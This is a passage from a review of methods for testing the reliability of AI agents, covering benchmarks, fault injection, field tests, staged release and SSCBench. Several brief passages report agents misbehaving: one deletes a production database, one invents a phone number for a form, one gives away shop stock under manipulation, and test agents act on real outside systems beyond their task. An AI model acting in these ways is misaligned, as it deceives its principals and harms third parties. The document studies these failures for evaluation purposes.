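where Acc₀ is the normal accuracy. An agent that falls from 80% to 72% scores 0.9, and so does one that falls from 40% to 36%. The score therefore measures how much of its ability an agent keeps, and a weak agent can do well on it. If accuracy happens to rise under the changed conditions, the score stays at 1. Chance matters a good deal on the airline tasks, because in a single pass through 26 tasks one more failure lowers accuracy by almost four percentage points.

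Most agents had little trouble with faults or new formats, and 12 of the 15 scored 0.95 or more for faults. Rephrasing separated them better, with scores from 0.76 to 0.96. Rabanser and colleagues find this counterintuitive, since an agent that copes with a failing tool might be expected to cope with a typing error. They suggest that task structure plays a part. In τ-bench, a misread request still leads to one of a few possible tool calls, and most of the newest models lost little accuracy. In GAIA, a misread question can start a different web search, and several models lost much more.

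The rephrased tasks were not always equivalent to the originals. One sample question asks for the population of the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands. One of its rewrites mentions France and asks directly for the population of Paris, which spares the agent two steps of reasoning. The study describes automatic filters for formatting remnants and very short rewrites, but no check that the rewrites kept the original meaning. A rewrite could also omit a necessary detail, and the agent would then lose points for the rewriter's mistake. Testers who rely on this metric should have people check at least a sample of the rewrites.

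### Two years of new models

The study found that reliability improved much less than accuracy over 24 months of model releases. Its overall reliability score is the average of consistency, robustness and predictability. The team reports safety separately so that a good average cannot hide a rare but severe failure. Overall reliability rose moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA, where GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors.

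The contrast between accuracy and reliability is partly due to the scoring. On the tracker, accuracy ranges from 16.7% to 80.0%, while overall reliability ranges only from 0.69 to 0.87. But robustness makes up a third of the overall reliability score, and even the least accurate agent scores 0.92 on it, which leaves little room for improvement. Outcome consistency also falls when agents go from failing a task every time to solving it sometimes. The separate metrics are more informative than the average.

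Predictability is the clearest example of this. After each task, the team asked the agent how confident it was, from 0 to 100, that it had succeeded. Calibration has improved markedly, so newer models' confidence ratings are closer to their overall success rates. Discrimination is the probability that a task the agent solved received a higher confidence rating than one it failed, so 0.5 is equivalent to guessing. It improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, and the best agent reaches 0.75. An airline that wants its agent to pass doubtful cases to staff needs discrimination more than calibration. An agent that reports 70% confidence on every case, and is right 70% of the time, is perfectly calibrated, but its ratings can't be used to choose which cases to pass on.

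On safety, the newest models broke the fewest rules. The most common violation on τ-bench was charging or refunding the wrong amount. GPT-4o judged whether the models had broken rules, which the team lists as a limitation because its judgements can be unreliable.

Larger models did not do better on every metric. Smaller models were often at least as consistent, perhaps because larger models can solve a task in more ways. Models that reason at length before answering were generally more reliable than others, but their reliability improved less than their accuracy.

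These metrics would be redundant for an agent that is always right, because it would also be consistent. Rabanser and colleagues accept this but point out that current agents are far from perfect accuracy, and that two agents with the same accuracy can fail in very different ways. In the tracker, the six most accurate agents are also the six with the highest overall reliability. Robustness to rephrasing follows accuracy much less closely, so an airline choosing between agents could not judge it from their accuracy alone. The best robustness score, 0.96, belongs to an agent with 50.3% accuracy, while one with 79.1% accuracy scores 0.85.

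Another objection is that consistency is not always desirable. A brainstorming tool that produces the same ideas every time is of little use, and an agent that knows several ways to do a task may get past an obstacle that stops a less flexible one. The study addresses this by letting users weight each metric by its importance in their application, or leave it out. For a flight change, the airline needs the same outcome every time, but it may not care about the order of the steps. However, overall scores calculated with different weights cannot be compared.

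### How often an agent meets a fault

For the fault test, the team gave each call a 20% chance of triggering a fault. The chance that a run of n calls includes at least one fault is 1 − 0.8ⁿ. A run of three calls includes a fault 49% of the time, and a run of ten calls 89% of the time. Because the agent decides how many calls to make, its behaviour partly determines how hard the test is.

Suppose two agents each recover from 90% of faults, and each call has a 2% chance of ruining the run. The agent that makes three calls keeps 0.98³, or 94%, of its normal accuracy, while the agent that makes ten calls keeps 0.98¹⁰, or 82%. The second agent scores worse on fault robustness although it handles each fault just as well. Its extra calls may even come from being more careful, such as rereading a reservation after changing it.

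The lower score is correct for an airline that wants to know how often customers will suffer, because longer runs also meet more faults in real use. But anyone using the score to compare how well the agents recover would draw the wrong conclusion. If the tester also records how many faults each agent met, they can separate the effect of meeting more faults from the effect of recovering less well.

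The agents in the Princeton study encountered far fewer faults than the 20% rate suggests. The study describes retrying as something the agent may do, but in its published pseudocode the software around the tool retries first, up to three times, with success rates of 30%, 50% and 70%. All three retries fail in 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3, or 10.5%, of cases, so a fault reaches the agent in only about 2% of calls. At that rate, 6% of three-call runs and 19% of ten-call runs include a fault that the agent has to deal with. The high scores for fault robustness are therefore weak evidence that agents handle faults well.

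Most of the faults were also easy to recognise, because 90% were timeouts, server errors, refused requests or network failures, all of which produce an error. The rest were truncated, malformed or empty replies. None of the faults involved a tool falsely reporting success, which is much harder for an agent to notice.

Independent faults are also easier to handle than a real outage. If each call has an independent 20% chance of failing, an immediate retry works 80% of the time. But if a reservation system is down for ten minutes, every retry in that time fails, so the agent has to wait, find another way or tell the customer.

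### Combining the changes in ReliabilityBench

The Princeton study changes one condition at a time, whereas *ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2025) combines repeated runs, reworded tasks and tool faults. It defines a "reliability surface", R(k, ε, λ), which is the chance that all k runs succeed (pass^k) at perturbation level ε and fault level λ. R(2, 0, 0) is the ordinary pass^2, and R(2, 0.2, 0.2) is the chance that two runs both succeed when tasks are reworded and tools fail. The surface can reveal an agent that copes with either difficulty alone but not with both at once.

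The tasks cover scheduling, travel, customer support and online shopping. At ε = 0.1, the test replaces words with synonyms, changes date formats and reorders the requirements. At ε = 0.2, it also paraphrases the request, adds irrelevant details and has the user correct something partway through. As in τ-bench, a program checks the final state, for example whether Bob has a confirmed reservation on the cheapest flight from London to Paris.

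The fault injector sits between the agent and the tools. At λ = 0.2, it gives each call a 17.5% chance of a fault and picks the type at random. To simulate a timeout or a temporary limit on requests, it returns an error message without running the tool. To simulate outdated data or a changed format, it runs the tool and alters the reply. Unlike the Princeton software, it does not retry, so every fault reaches the agent.

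Gupta tested Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o, each with two agent designs. ReAct alternates between reasoning and tool calls, and Reflexion adds a step in which the agent reviews its own failures. When tasks were reworded at ε = 0.2, Gemini's success rate fell from 96.9% to 88.1% and GPT-4o's fell from 95.0% to 88.8%. With both rewording and faults, Gemini's pass^2 was 84.0%.

Faults lowered Gemini's success by 7.5 percentage points with ReAct and by 10 points with Reflexion. ReAct recovered from 38 of 47 faults and Reflexion from 35 of 52. Gupta infers that ReAct, the simpler design, is more robust, but the numbers are too small to be sure. Reflexion met more faults at the same setting, perhaps by chance or perhaps because it made more calls (1.8 additional calls per fault, compared with ReAct's 1.2).

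The domains also differed in how often their runs were exposed to faults. With ReAct and no faults, scheduling tasks took 2.1 calls on average and travel tasks 5.4. At a fault rate of 17.5% per call, about a third of scheduling runs and nearly two-thirds of travel runs would include at least one fault. So if faults reduce performance more on travel tasks, a tester cannot conclude that the agent recovers less well in that domain.

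The experiment has only 20 tasks and two runs per configuration, and it tests two models that are now old. Gemini's drop from 96.9% to 88.1% amounts to 14 more failures in 160 runs, and those runs repeat the same 20 tasks. In a separate experiment comparing fault types, limits on requests did the most damage, with a success rate of 93.75%, against 98.75% for timeouts. Each type had 80 runs, so there were five failures with request limits and one with timeouts.

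Gupta nevertheless advises companies to expect 70–80% success in production from an agent that scores 90% on a benchmark. The experiment includes no production data, so this is a guess. ReliabilityBench is more useful as a design for larger tests than as evidence about particular agents.

### Longer tasks meet more faults

*AgentCE-Bench* (Yang, Song and colleagues, 2026) injects faults into much longer tasks. Agents fill gaps in a grid, such as a weekly course timetable. Each gap has 25 candidate courses, and the choice must satisfy rules for that gap and for the whole timetable, such as a limit on the total price. Some candidates fit the gap but make a valid timetable impossible. All the data sit in fixed files, so the same call always returns the same answer unless the tester makes the tool fail.

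In the fault experiment, the test rejected tool calls at random with a probability of 0, 0.1 or 0.3. Performance dropped noticeably at 0.1 and further at 0.3. The drop was largest on the harder timetables with more gaps. The model, Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, averages about 156 steps per task. If each step is one tool call, a rejection rate of 0.1 means about 16 failures per task, so nearly every run would include several.

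This helps explain why the result differs so much from the near-perfect fault scores in the Princeton study, where an average of only 0.2 faults would reach the agent in a ten-call run. It may also explain why performance fell more on timetables with more gaps, which require more calls and so lead to more rejections. The experiment cannot show whether the model also recovers less well on hard tasks. It used one model and one of the benchmark's six domains, with a single timetable for each combination of gaps and misleading candidates, so it is better evidence of a general decline than of its exact size.

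### Generating new conditions for each test

If testers publish a fixed set of perturbed tasks, developers can prepare agents for those too. Rabanser and colleagues therefore call for benchmarks that generate new task variants for each test. The tester would set parameters, such as which fields to rename, how to arrange a reply or how often a tool fails. The researchers also want testers to repeat the tests at regular intervals, because an agent that used to work may fail after its tools change.

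The team's experience with GAIA supports the call for new test material. The team found and closed three routes by which agents could reach the correct answers: a file that the agents could open contained the answers, a file path revealed the name of the benchmark, and websites hosted copies of the questions with their answers. Newly generated tasks would have had no published answers to find, but renaming a field in an old task does not hide its answer.

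The study also recommends that companies set minimum scores for consistency and safety before they deploy an agent, with higher minimums for agents that act more independently. An agent that fails one time in ten can still be useful if a programmer reviews every suggestion, but one that issues refunds unattended would need to fail much less often. Princeton University has presented the framework to NIST in a comment on one of the agency's drafts.

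Rabanser and colleagues go further, arguing that tests of this kind could have exposed the faults behind well-known incidents before release. For the Replit assistant that deleted a production database, they suggest testing whether the prohibition still held when users rephrased their instructions. This is a sensible test, but they chose it knowing what had gone wrong, and they did not run it on the assistant. They describe their two benchmarks, with one scaffold each, as a starting point and say other scaffolds could give quite different results. They also warn that testing at temperature zero may make agents look more reliable than they are at the settings companies use.

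A larger difficulty is deciding which changes to make and how often. Traditional reliability engineering starts from an operational profile, which describes the demands on a system in use and how often each occurs. Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that agents have no such profile, because they can encounter web pages, tools and instructions that nobody listed in advance. They propose measuring what they can now while working on the formal definitions. Until then, testers have to choose a fault rate, such as 20%, themselves. If rephrasing lowers an agent's accuracy by a tenth, the developer has found a weakness to fix, but the airline still doesn't know how many of its customers write like that or how often its booking system fails.

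## The case for testing agents in real or near-real use

Some evaluators think that evidence about an agent's reliability has to come from the setting where it will be used. An airline, for example, can learn how its customers write and how often its booking system fails by watching its own customers and system. Tabassi, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) make this case in *How can we best evaluate agentic AI?*, a summary of a workshop that Carnegie Mellon University and the think tank Brookings held in October 2025. They say a closed test can never describe an agent completely, because the agent does its work through a long exchange with people and software. They recommend pilots and other trials in which real people use the agent. They also want companies to keep watching an agent after release, because it may behave differently once its users or tools change.

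In a simulator, the tester writes the code behind E, which in the earlier notation governs how the tools and the customer respond. In an airline's daily business, E also depends on other passengers buying seats, on outages and on what a stranded customer decides to type, and nobody knows what E is.

This shows that contained tests are incomplete, which their defenders already accept, but not that the tests give wrong answers. The workshop summary also reports expert opinion rather than an experiment. Pilots are incomplete too. For example, an airline that tests an agent for six weeks in spring learns little about how it would handle a snowstorm at Christmas.

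### A few long tasks, studied closely

*Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues, 2026) describes open-world evaluation, the method that differs most from a benchmark. An open-world evaluation typically takes place on live services and consists of one or very few tasks that would take a person days or weeks. People may help the agent past obstacles unrelated to the ability being tested. The evaluators read the logs closely instead of computing a single score. An evaluation can lack one or two of these features and still count as open-world.

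The team, which shares several members with the Princeton reliability study, had an agent build a simple iPhone app and publish it in Apple's App Store. The agent used Claude Opus 4.6 in a scaffold called OpenClaw and had its own computer, email account and Apple developer account. After two rehearsals that stopped before submission, the agent did the real run. It took about 45 minutes to write a breathing-exercise app, put a privacy policy online, fill in Apple's forms and submit the app. It then checked on the review for ten days, until Apple approved the app.

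People stepped in five times. Kapoor and colleagues blame the agent for only one of these interventions, when it lost track of login details it had received earlier. They attribute the other four to approval steps, Apple's security rules and a crash of the scaffold, and they acknowledge that excusing the crash was a judgement call. Excusing it is reasonable in a test of what the model can do, but the crash counts in a test of reliability because the scaffold is part of the agent.

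The logs also show that the agent made up a phone number for Apple's form, although it had asked for help with the login details. No check of the outcome would have caught this. The app was in the store, so a program that checked only for that would have given full marks. It would also have missed that a sound switch does nothing and that about $975 of the roughly $1,000 cost went on checking the review status. Partway through, the agent reorganised these checks without prompting and cut its running cost from $35 to $3 an hour.

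A real setting can also expose the agent to people whose motives no test designer scripted. Kapoor and colleagues list other open-world evaluations, including one in which Anthropic and Andon Labs let Claude run a small shop. Claude fell for manipulation and gave away stock.

The drawback of this kind of test is its small sample. One success in one run is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true success rate as low as 5%. Kapoor and colleagues accept that a result like theirs shows what an agent can do under favourable conditions, not how reliably it does it, and that the method cannot rank agents, because two runs of one agent may differ more than two agents do. The test also cannot be repeated exactly. Outsiders can check the analysis using the team's published logs, but an agent that attempts the task next year may find an account of this attempt online.

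The failures are more informative than the success, because a single invented phone number proves that the agent can invent one. But a live test reveals only the failures that its conditions provoke. Apple's reviewers raised no serious objections, so the experiment could not show how the agent handles a rejection. A simulated App Store could have tested this by rejecting the app in every run.

### Three levels of testing in NIST's pilot

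NIST's programme *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI*, or ARIA, gives up less control. Five organisations submitted seven applications for its pilot, which Amironesei, Godil and colleagues (2025) report on in *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)*. The three tasks were planning meals, planning trips and discussing a television series without giving away the plot. Schwartz, Fiscus and colleagues (2024), in *NIST Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) Pilot Evaluation Plan*, explain that these harmless tasks stand in for risky ones. Plot spoilers, for example, represent dangerous information that a model should withhold.

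Each application went through three levels of testing:

- In *model testing*, the testers send a fixed list of prompts, such as a request for a hamburger recipe that suits someone with a nut allergy.
- In *red teaming*, people deliberately try to make the application break its rules, for instance by getting it to recommend a forbidden ingredient.
- In *field testing*, people use the application for a purpose of their own, such as planning a meal around their own diet. They chat for as long as they like and then answer a questionnaire, which asks among other things how likely they are to cook the meal.

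Annotators labelled conversations from all three levels. Schwartz and colleagues also required that every application could return to the same initial state for each session, so field testing kept one of the controls used in benchmarks.

Field testing reveals what people choose to ask, what they notice and how they intend to use the answer, none of which a list of prompts can show. *Reality Check* (2025) adds that field-test results are harder to inflate through training, because a developer can hardly anticipate the varied prompts of thousands of testers. The pilot used far fewer testers. In *Branching Out*, Greenberg, Hall and colleagues (2025) report results for three of the applications, based on 51 red teamers and 19 field testers. Scores run from 0 to 10, with higher scores indicating a greater risk of poor or rule-breaking answers.

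| Application | Model testing | Red teaming | Field testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trip planner | 0.72 | 2.88 | 2.36 |
| Television guide | 2.29 | 3.55 | 4.29 |
| Meal planner | 6.30 | 3.39 | 2.80 |

The trip planner and the television guide looked safest in model testing, as an advocate of field testing would expect, but the meal planner looked by far the worst. Greenberg and colleagues offer three possible explanations for the meal planner's result: users may have missed mistakes that annotators noticed, the application may perform poorly on isolated automated prompts, or the prompts may not resemble the way people plan meals.

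The detailed scores in NIST (2025) suggest that the first explanation is not the main one. Annotators also labelled the field conversations, and their labels alone give the meal planner a score of 3.56, still far below 6.30. The prompts are a more likely cause. All eight concern hamburgers and hot dogs for the Fourth of July, and two open with "Actually, this is what I meant", which makes little sense when the application receives each prompt separately. If the prompts were the cause, the fixed test was harsher than real use. The samples are too small to settle the question, and because the scores come without margins of error, Greenberg and colleagues do not allow anyone to use them to rank models.

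Without an answer key, the pilot's annotators could not tell whether a conversation had broken a rule in 111 of their 741 judgements. When an agent changes flights, someone can still compare the reservation with what the customer wanted, so Schwartz and colleagues go too far in calling tests with known correct answers irrelevant for multipurpose systems. The pilot's three tasks involved giving information, not changing records, so it is more useful as a model for organising a field test than as evidence of how agents behave in one. Despite the definition of reliability NIST uses, no part of the score measures whether an application would do equally well a second time.

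### Releasing an agent to a few customers first

A company can go further and let the agent serve some of its customers. In a staged release, an airline might send 1% of its chats to the new agent and leave the rest to its staff or the previous version. If failures stay below a limit the airline set beforehand, it raises the share to 10%, then to 50%. Otherwise, it switches everyone back.

Unlike field testers with assigned tasks, these customers have real flights to catch. Outages and sold-out seats occur at their actual rates, so the airline doesn't have to guess them. The airline also gets more runs than would be practical in an open-world evaluation. The earliest stage exposes the fewest customers to mistakes, but it is also the least likely to reveal a rare failure. Suppose the airline handles 20,000 chats a week and the agent makes a serious mistake in one chat out of a thousand. At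 a 1% share, the agent handles 200 chats in the first week, and the chance that at least one contains the mistake is only 18%. At a 10% share, the chance is 86%.

A more cautious variant has the agent propose each step while an employee decides what to do. Once the employee departs from a proposal, the test no longer shows what the agent would have done alone, because the agent's later choices depend partly on the employee's. For example, if the agent proposes to search for flights and the employee opens the reservation instead, the agent chooses its next step after reading a reservation it had not asked for.

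### Reading the trajectories of agents in use

During a staged release, a company can count the chats that went wrong only if it can identify them. Users complain about some failures, but the company has to review trajectories to find the others. The scaffold records every message, tool call and reply, and a program flags suspicious runs, such as those with repeated errors or unusually large refunds. People then read the flagged runs and a random sample of the rest. Without the random sample, the company would learn only about the kinds of failure the program checks for, and it could not estimate how common failures are.

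Such a review can show directly how often the booking system timed out, how customers phrased their requests and whether the agent read the reservation before it promised anything. Testers can use these findings to choose realistic fault rates and rewordings for controlled tests. They should do so with some care, because the record contains only the conditions that this agent's calls led to. A new version that opens reservations earlier or searches twice as often will encounter a different mix of conditions.

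Reviewing agents' records is slow, and the results are uncertain. According to Kapoor and colleagues, the record of a long task can reach hundreds of millions of tokens, and no review is sure to find everything of interest. Tabassi and colleagues want records to include the options an agent rejected and its reasons, but they also worry that too much detail would overwhelm reviewers. AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, offers an open-source tool called Transect that helps evaluators choose what to examine and check their interpretations against the transcript. But no tool supplies the correct answer. If an airline's AI agent refuses a refund and the customer leaves, the reviewer still has to work out whether the airline's policy allowed one.

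### Risks to people outside the test

A mistake on a live service can affect people who never agreed to take part in the test, whereas a tester can undo a mistake in a simulator by resetting the database. In 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and AISI all reported that agents under test had acted on real systems belonging to others.

AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes a cybersecurity task on which agents took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations in 10 of 122 runs. AISI found no evidence that this caused real-world harm. It had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off some of the usual safety filters, so the proportion doesn't show how often agents would do this in ordinary use. Help Net Security's *AI agent deception moves from theory to reality in UK cyber tests* (2026) describes three incidents that Anthropic found among 141,006 of its own test runs.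 Those agents should have had no internet access, but someone had misconfigured the test environment. OpenAI reported a similar error. If each incident took up a single run, a reviewer who read a thousand of Anthropic's runs at random would have had about a 2% chance of finding one.

Contained tests can therefore have this problem too, since a faulty barrier can turn one into a live test without anybody noticing. A test on live services has no barrier, so the tester must limit the possible damage in other ways. AISI concluded that evaluators should have to justify internet access each time, watch runs as they happen and assume when designing a test that a capable agent may exceed its task. In some runs, faulty instructions had led the agent to treat the task as having no permitted solution, so AISI now also checks that one exists. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating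 dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that the institute resumed most of its testing after making such changes.

An airline running a live pilot test would take similar precautions by giving the agent access only to the services it needs, capping refunds and having someone ready to stop a run. Kapoor and colleagues took some of these steps and checked on their agent daily, but discovered the invented phone number only afterwards. They now recommend automatic monitoring during the run. Every precaution also makes the test a little less realistic, which weakens the reason for running it live. If an employee must approve any refund above $50, the airline can't learn how the agent would handle larger refunds on its own.

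Even in a real setting, an agent may behave differently than it would in real use if it thinks it is being tested. AISI could not establish how far its agents believed they were in a fictional scenario. Kapoor and colleagues told their agent that they were evaluating it. They reasoned that this does not matter for capability, because an agent that publishes an app has shown that it can, but it may matter a good deal for reliability. They had also told the agent that they would count avoidable requests for help, and suspect that this encouraged it to invent the phone number.

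### Whether a change to the agent helped

People who prefer controlled tests also reply that an observation nobody can repeat may reveal a problem but cannot show whether a change to the agent fixed it. Suppose an airline rewrites its agent's instructions in early January, and the share of failed chats falls from 4% to 3%. The holiday rush ended in the same week, so the agent may have had easier customers. In the study of computer-use agents, each agent faced the same tasks before and after its instructions were made clearer, so the improvement could be attributed to that change. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) notes that controlled conditions also permit statistical predictions about similar tasks.

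This reply is decisive against a single open-world run but weaker against staged release, because the airline can assign chats at random to the old and the new instructions during the same week. No conversation happens twice, but the two groups face the same rush and the same outages on average, so the airline can attribute a large enough difference to the instructions. But this can take many chats. The airline needs about 5,300 in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop in failures from 4% to 3% at the usual 5% significance level. If the failure is a wrongly cancelled booking, and the change halves its rate from one in 1,000 to one in 2,000, the airline needs about 47,000 chats in each group, and dozens of customers lose their bookings during the comparison.

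It is cheaper and safer to find rare, costly failures in use and then study them in a simulator. The tester restores the database to its state before the failed chat, gives the simulated customer the same request and runs the old and new agents many times each. This works if the record contains the cause of the failure. If the agent failed because another passenger bought a seat between two of its calls, and the scaffold logged only the agent's side, the rebuilt case will not include that purchase.

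## Whether the same test case exposes every run to the same conditions

When evaluators repeat a fixed task, the agent may encounter different conditions in each run. Evaluators can treat these differences as part of the agent's behaviour, but critics worry that a single failure rate then combines runs of very different difficulty. Using SSCBench, He and colleagues measured how much the conditions vary when the task, the fault and the agent stay the same.

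### Evidence before use, after use or never

The benchmark's main example is the suppressed update, in which the booking tool reports a flight change that it never made. The agent may re-read the reservation before telling the customer about the change, after telling them, or not at all. It may tell the customer the same false thing in every run, but it had a reason to doubt the change only in runs where it re-read the reservation first.

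A tester needs exact definitions to sort runs into these groups. Every *injected fault* in SSCBench makes a tool return a false statement while the database supports a different statement.

*Valid counterevidence* is one or more tool results that contradict the false statement. It must come from a source at least as authoritative as the faulty reply and concern the same reservation and the same requested change, and the tester must not have altered it. Combined with what the agent has already seen, it must also be enough to show that the statement is false. Suppose a shop's tool reports the wrong colour for an item a customer ordered. The product page lists every colour on sale, so it contradicts the report only once the agent knows which variant the customer bought.

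*First use* is the first time after the fault that the content of a message, tool call or handoff depends on the fact in question. It counts whether the agent gets the fact right or wrong, so runs without a mistake also have a first use. Looking the fact up doesn't count. An agent *relies on* the fault if it treats the false statement as true at any point.

If T_E is the step at which the counterevidence is complete and T_S is the step of first use, each run falls into one of three categories:

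- evidence before use: T_E < T_S
- evidence after use: T_S < T_E < ∞
- no evidence during the run: T_E = ∞

### How the benchmark works

SSCBench adds four types of fault to τ-bench's airline and online shop. Besides the suppressed update, a tool may give a return date that is too early, the wrong kind of payment method, or the wrong option for an ordered item. When the return date or payment method is wrong, the same reply also contains evidence of the fault. For instance, the record with the false return date still shows the correct outbound flight, which is later than that date. For the suppressed update and the wrong item option, whether the agent sees such evidence in time depends on the calls it makes.

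He and colleagues wrote 602 candidate cases and screened them until they had 30 of each type, or 120 in all. They kept a case only if they could show a permitted sequence of calls that would reveal the counterevidence before first use. An agent that never saw the evidence therefore still had a way to reach it.

Five agents took the test with the same scaffold, instructions and simulated customer. Each agent faced a fault only in tasks it had first solved without one. Three agents attempted each case three times and the other two attempted it once, for a total of 1,191 runs. The fault took effect in all but two runs.

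Software located the evidence and the first use in each run. To check the software, three people independently labelled 120 runs without seeing its labels or which agent had produced each run, and a fourth settled every disagreement. The three labellers' Fleiss' kappa, where 1 is complete agreement, was 0.97 for whether the agent relied on the fault and 0.99 for the timing of the evidence. The software matched the final human labels on reliance in 111 of 120 runs and on timing in 66 of the 70 runs where the timing categories applied. It is accurate enough to support the large differences below, but a single mislabelled run could considerably change the results for some of the smallest groups.

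### When the evidence arrived

The main results use one run of each agent on each case. The table shows when the counterevidence reached each agent in the 141 runs with a suppressed update.

| Agent | Before first use | After first use | Never |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 29 | 0 | 0 |
| DeepSeek Flash | 25 | 1 | 4 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 2 | 20 | 3 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 1 | 6 | 20 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0 | 0 | 30 |

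Luna always re-read the reservation before it used the result, while V4 Pro never saw the counterevidence. For the wrong item option, the agents saw the counterevidence before using the result in 40 runs, afterwards in 49 and never in two. For the return date and the payment method, where the counterevidence came with the fault, the agents had it in time in all 299 runs.

Most of the variation in the table is between agents, but some is between runs of the same agent on the same case. Three agents repeated their cases, and in 11 of the 89 groups of runs that shared an agent and a case, the runs fell into more than one category. Each group had at most three runs, so further repetition would probably have revealed more such groups. Two of the three agents ran at temperature zero, but Bjarnason and colleagues found with coding agents that this setting does not make runs identical. *Recursive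 Semantic Divergence for LLM Agent Consistency* (2026) therefore proposes measuring an agent's consistency only between points where the preceding history is the same.

The interface also had a large effect. In a paired experiment with four of the agents, He and colleagues removed a cue that prompted agents to re-read the reservation. The number of runs that had the evidence in time fell from 54 of 115 to none, and the number that relied on the false report rose from 76 to all 115. The agents still re-read the reservation in 18 runs, but too late. A developer who tidied the wording of a tool's replies could therefore change what the test measures without changing the task, the database or the fault.

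### What a single failure rate combines

Agents relied on the false report in 101 of the 141 runs with a suppressed update (72%). In 17 of those 101 runs, the agent saw counterevidence before it first used the report. In another 27 it saw counterevidence only afterwards, and in the remaining 57 it never saw any. The 72% is therefore not the rate at which agents ignore contrary evidence, because in 84 of the 101 failures the agent had seen none when it first used the report.

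The overall rate is a weighted average. If s is the share of runs in each category and f is the share of those runs that relied on the fault, then

failure rate = s_before · f_before + s_after · f_after + s_never · f_never

Agents relied on the false report in 17 of the 57 runs with timely evidence (30%) and in all 84 other runs. Weighting these rates by the shares in the table gives an overall failure rate of 0.40 × 0.30 + 0.19 × 1 + 0.40 × 1, or about 0.72. Without the cue, s_before was zero, and the failure rate rose to 100%.

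Making every agent re-read the reservation would not necessarily lower its failure rate to 30%, because the agents themselves determined which runs had timely evidence. Luna and DeepSeek Flash account for 54 of those 57 runs. Luna relied on the false report in one of its 29 runs, whereas Flash did so in roughly half of the runs in which it had already seen the old flight. Terra had the evidence in time twice and relied on the false report both times. The 30% is mainly an average of two very different agents and is weak evidence about the other three.

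Another paired experiment gives better evidence that the contradiction itself helps. He and colleagues altered the record so that it agreed with the false report. Reliance on the report rose from 47 to all 56 pairs for the suppressed update, and from 22 to all 25 for the item option. In a few cases, then, the true record had kept the agent from the error. The team does not claim that the experiment isolates the effect of timing.

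Agents with equal failure rates can also leave customers with different outcomes. V4 Pro and Terra both relied on the false report in every run. V4 Pro never found out that it was false, so its customers would have gone to the airport with the wrong booking. Terra usually re-read the reservation after making the claim. Across all agents, in 26 of the 27 runs with late evidence, the agent no longer maintained the false claim at the end. In 14 of the 17 runs where the agent had relied on the report despite timely evidence, it still maintained the claim. He and colleagues therefore want testers to report separately whether an agent prevented an error, withdrew it and repaired its effects. An agent that tells the customer the change failed has withdrawn its error but not repaired its effects, because someone still has to change the flight.

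The overall rate is still the right measure if an airline only wants to know how often the agent misinforms customers. But it isn't enough to explain a failure or choose a remedy, because the two models fail in different ways. V4 Pro needs something to make it check, perhaps a scaffold that re-reads every reservation after a change. Flash already checks but often ignores the result.

### Reporting the number of relevant runs

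He and colleagues recommend that testers classify every run by when the evidence arrived, and state how many runs support each claim. For Terra, a tester would report that it relied on the fault in all 25 runs and that the evidence arrived in time in two of them. Because Terra failed in both of those runs, the 95% confidence interval for its true failure rate with timely evidence is 34% to 100%. If timely evidence stayed that rare, the tester would need about 250 runs to collect 20 with it, and for V4 Pro even 250 runs might not produce any.

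A tester who wants to know how an agent handles contrary evidence can instead put that evidence in the same reply as the fault, as the return-date cases do. Every run then has the same condition, but the test no longer shows whether the agent would have looked for the evidence. Agents can miss evidence they already have. They relied on the false return date in all 149 runs and on the false payment method in 89 of 150.

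Software cannot yet classify runs without instructions written for each fault. He and colleagues gave a language model only the trajectory, the tool descriptions and the airline's or shop's policy, and asked it for the step at which the agent first relied on the fault. It was right in 34% of the runs, and in 49% when it was also told what the fault was. A second automated method, also informed about the fault, recognised reliance in about 90% of such runs when the evidence had appeared at some point, but in only 9% when it had not. This is a particular problem for reviewing agents in use. If an agent never re-reads the reservation, nothing in its record contradicts the tool, and a reviewer with only that record can hardly tell that anything went wrong.

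The percentages can't be assumed to hold for other systems, because they come from two simulated companies, four types of fault and five agents in one scaffold. The comparisons between early, late and missing evidence are descriptive, because the agents' own choices determined which group each run fell into. SSCBench also doesn't measure how often real booking tools falsely report success. But a few clear examples would have been enough to support its central finding, that a fixed test case can expose different runs to different conditions, and the benchmark found many.

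### The same difficulty in other fault tests

Other fault tests separate some of these conditions but not all. Yang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, planted plausible wrong answers in web search results and found that 14 models repeated them 68.0% of the time on average. They counted only cases in which the wrong answer had appeared in a search result, so an agent could not score well by never encountering it. The rate was 56.4% for questions the model could answer correctly without searching. For these questions, the model's own knowledge is a kind of contrary evidence, but the rate does not account for whether a search result contradicted the planted answer before the agent used it.

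A fault test can go wrong even earlier, if the agent never makes the call that the tester wants to corrupt. In *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do*, Gurram (2026) replaced one argument in an agent's first tool call with a wrong but valid value, such as Manchester for London, and paired each run with one in which the same model attempted the same task without interference. Across 1,085 pairs and seven older models, the error rate rose by 22.0 percentage points, from 52.4% to 74.5%. It rose by 44.7 points in the 376 pairs where the agent's calls ran without errors after the change.

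Gemini 2.0 Flash executed no tool in 165 of its 175 runs with the fault. It tended to write a tool call and a final answer together, and the scaffold accepted the answer without executing the call. Its error rate was about 95% with or without the fault. The increase of 0.6 points was the smallest of the seven models, so a tester who looked only at the increase would have ranked it as the most robust. Gurram calls the 44.7 points descriptive, because calculating it also meant selecting runs by what happened in them. But the Gemini result alone is a good reason to report how many runs met the fault.

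### Freezing the agent's actions

If an agent's choices make the conditions vary between runs, a tester can record those choices and replay them. Xu (2026), in *Idempotency Is Not Recovery*, recorded what two models proposed to do in 24 constructed cases, then replayed the proposals under faults without calling a model again. The 96 recorded responses contained 42 distinct proposals, each to add an alert, update a support ticket or move a case to its next state.

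The experiment tests the software that carries out an agent's actions. Suppose this software sends an update to a ticket system, then crashes after the system applies the update but before the software records the result. If the software resends the request, the system may apply the update twice. If the software assumes the update succeeded, it may be wrong the next time, if the crash comes before the system applies the update.

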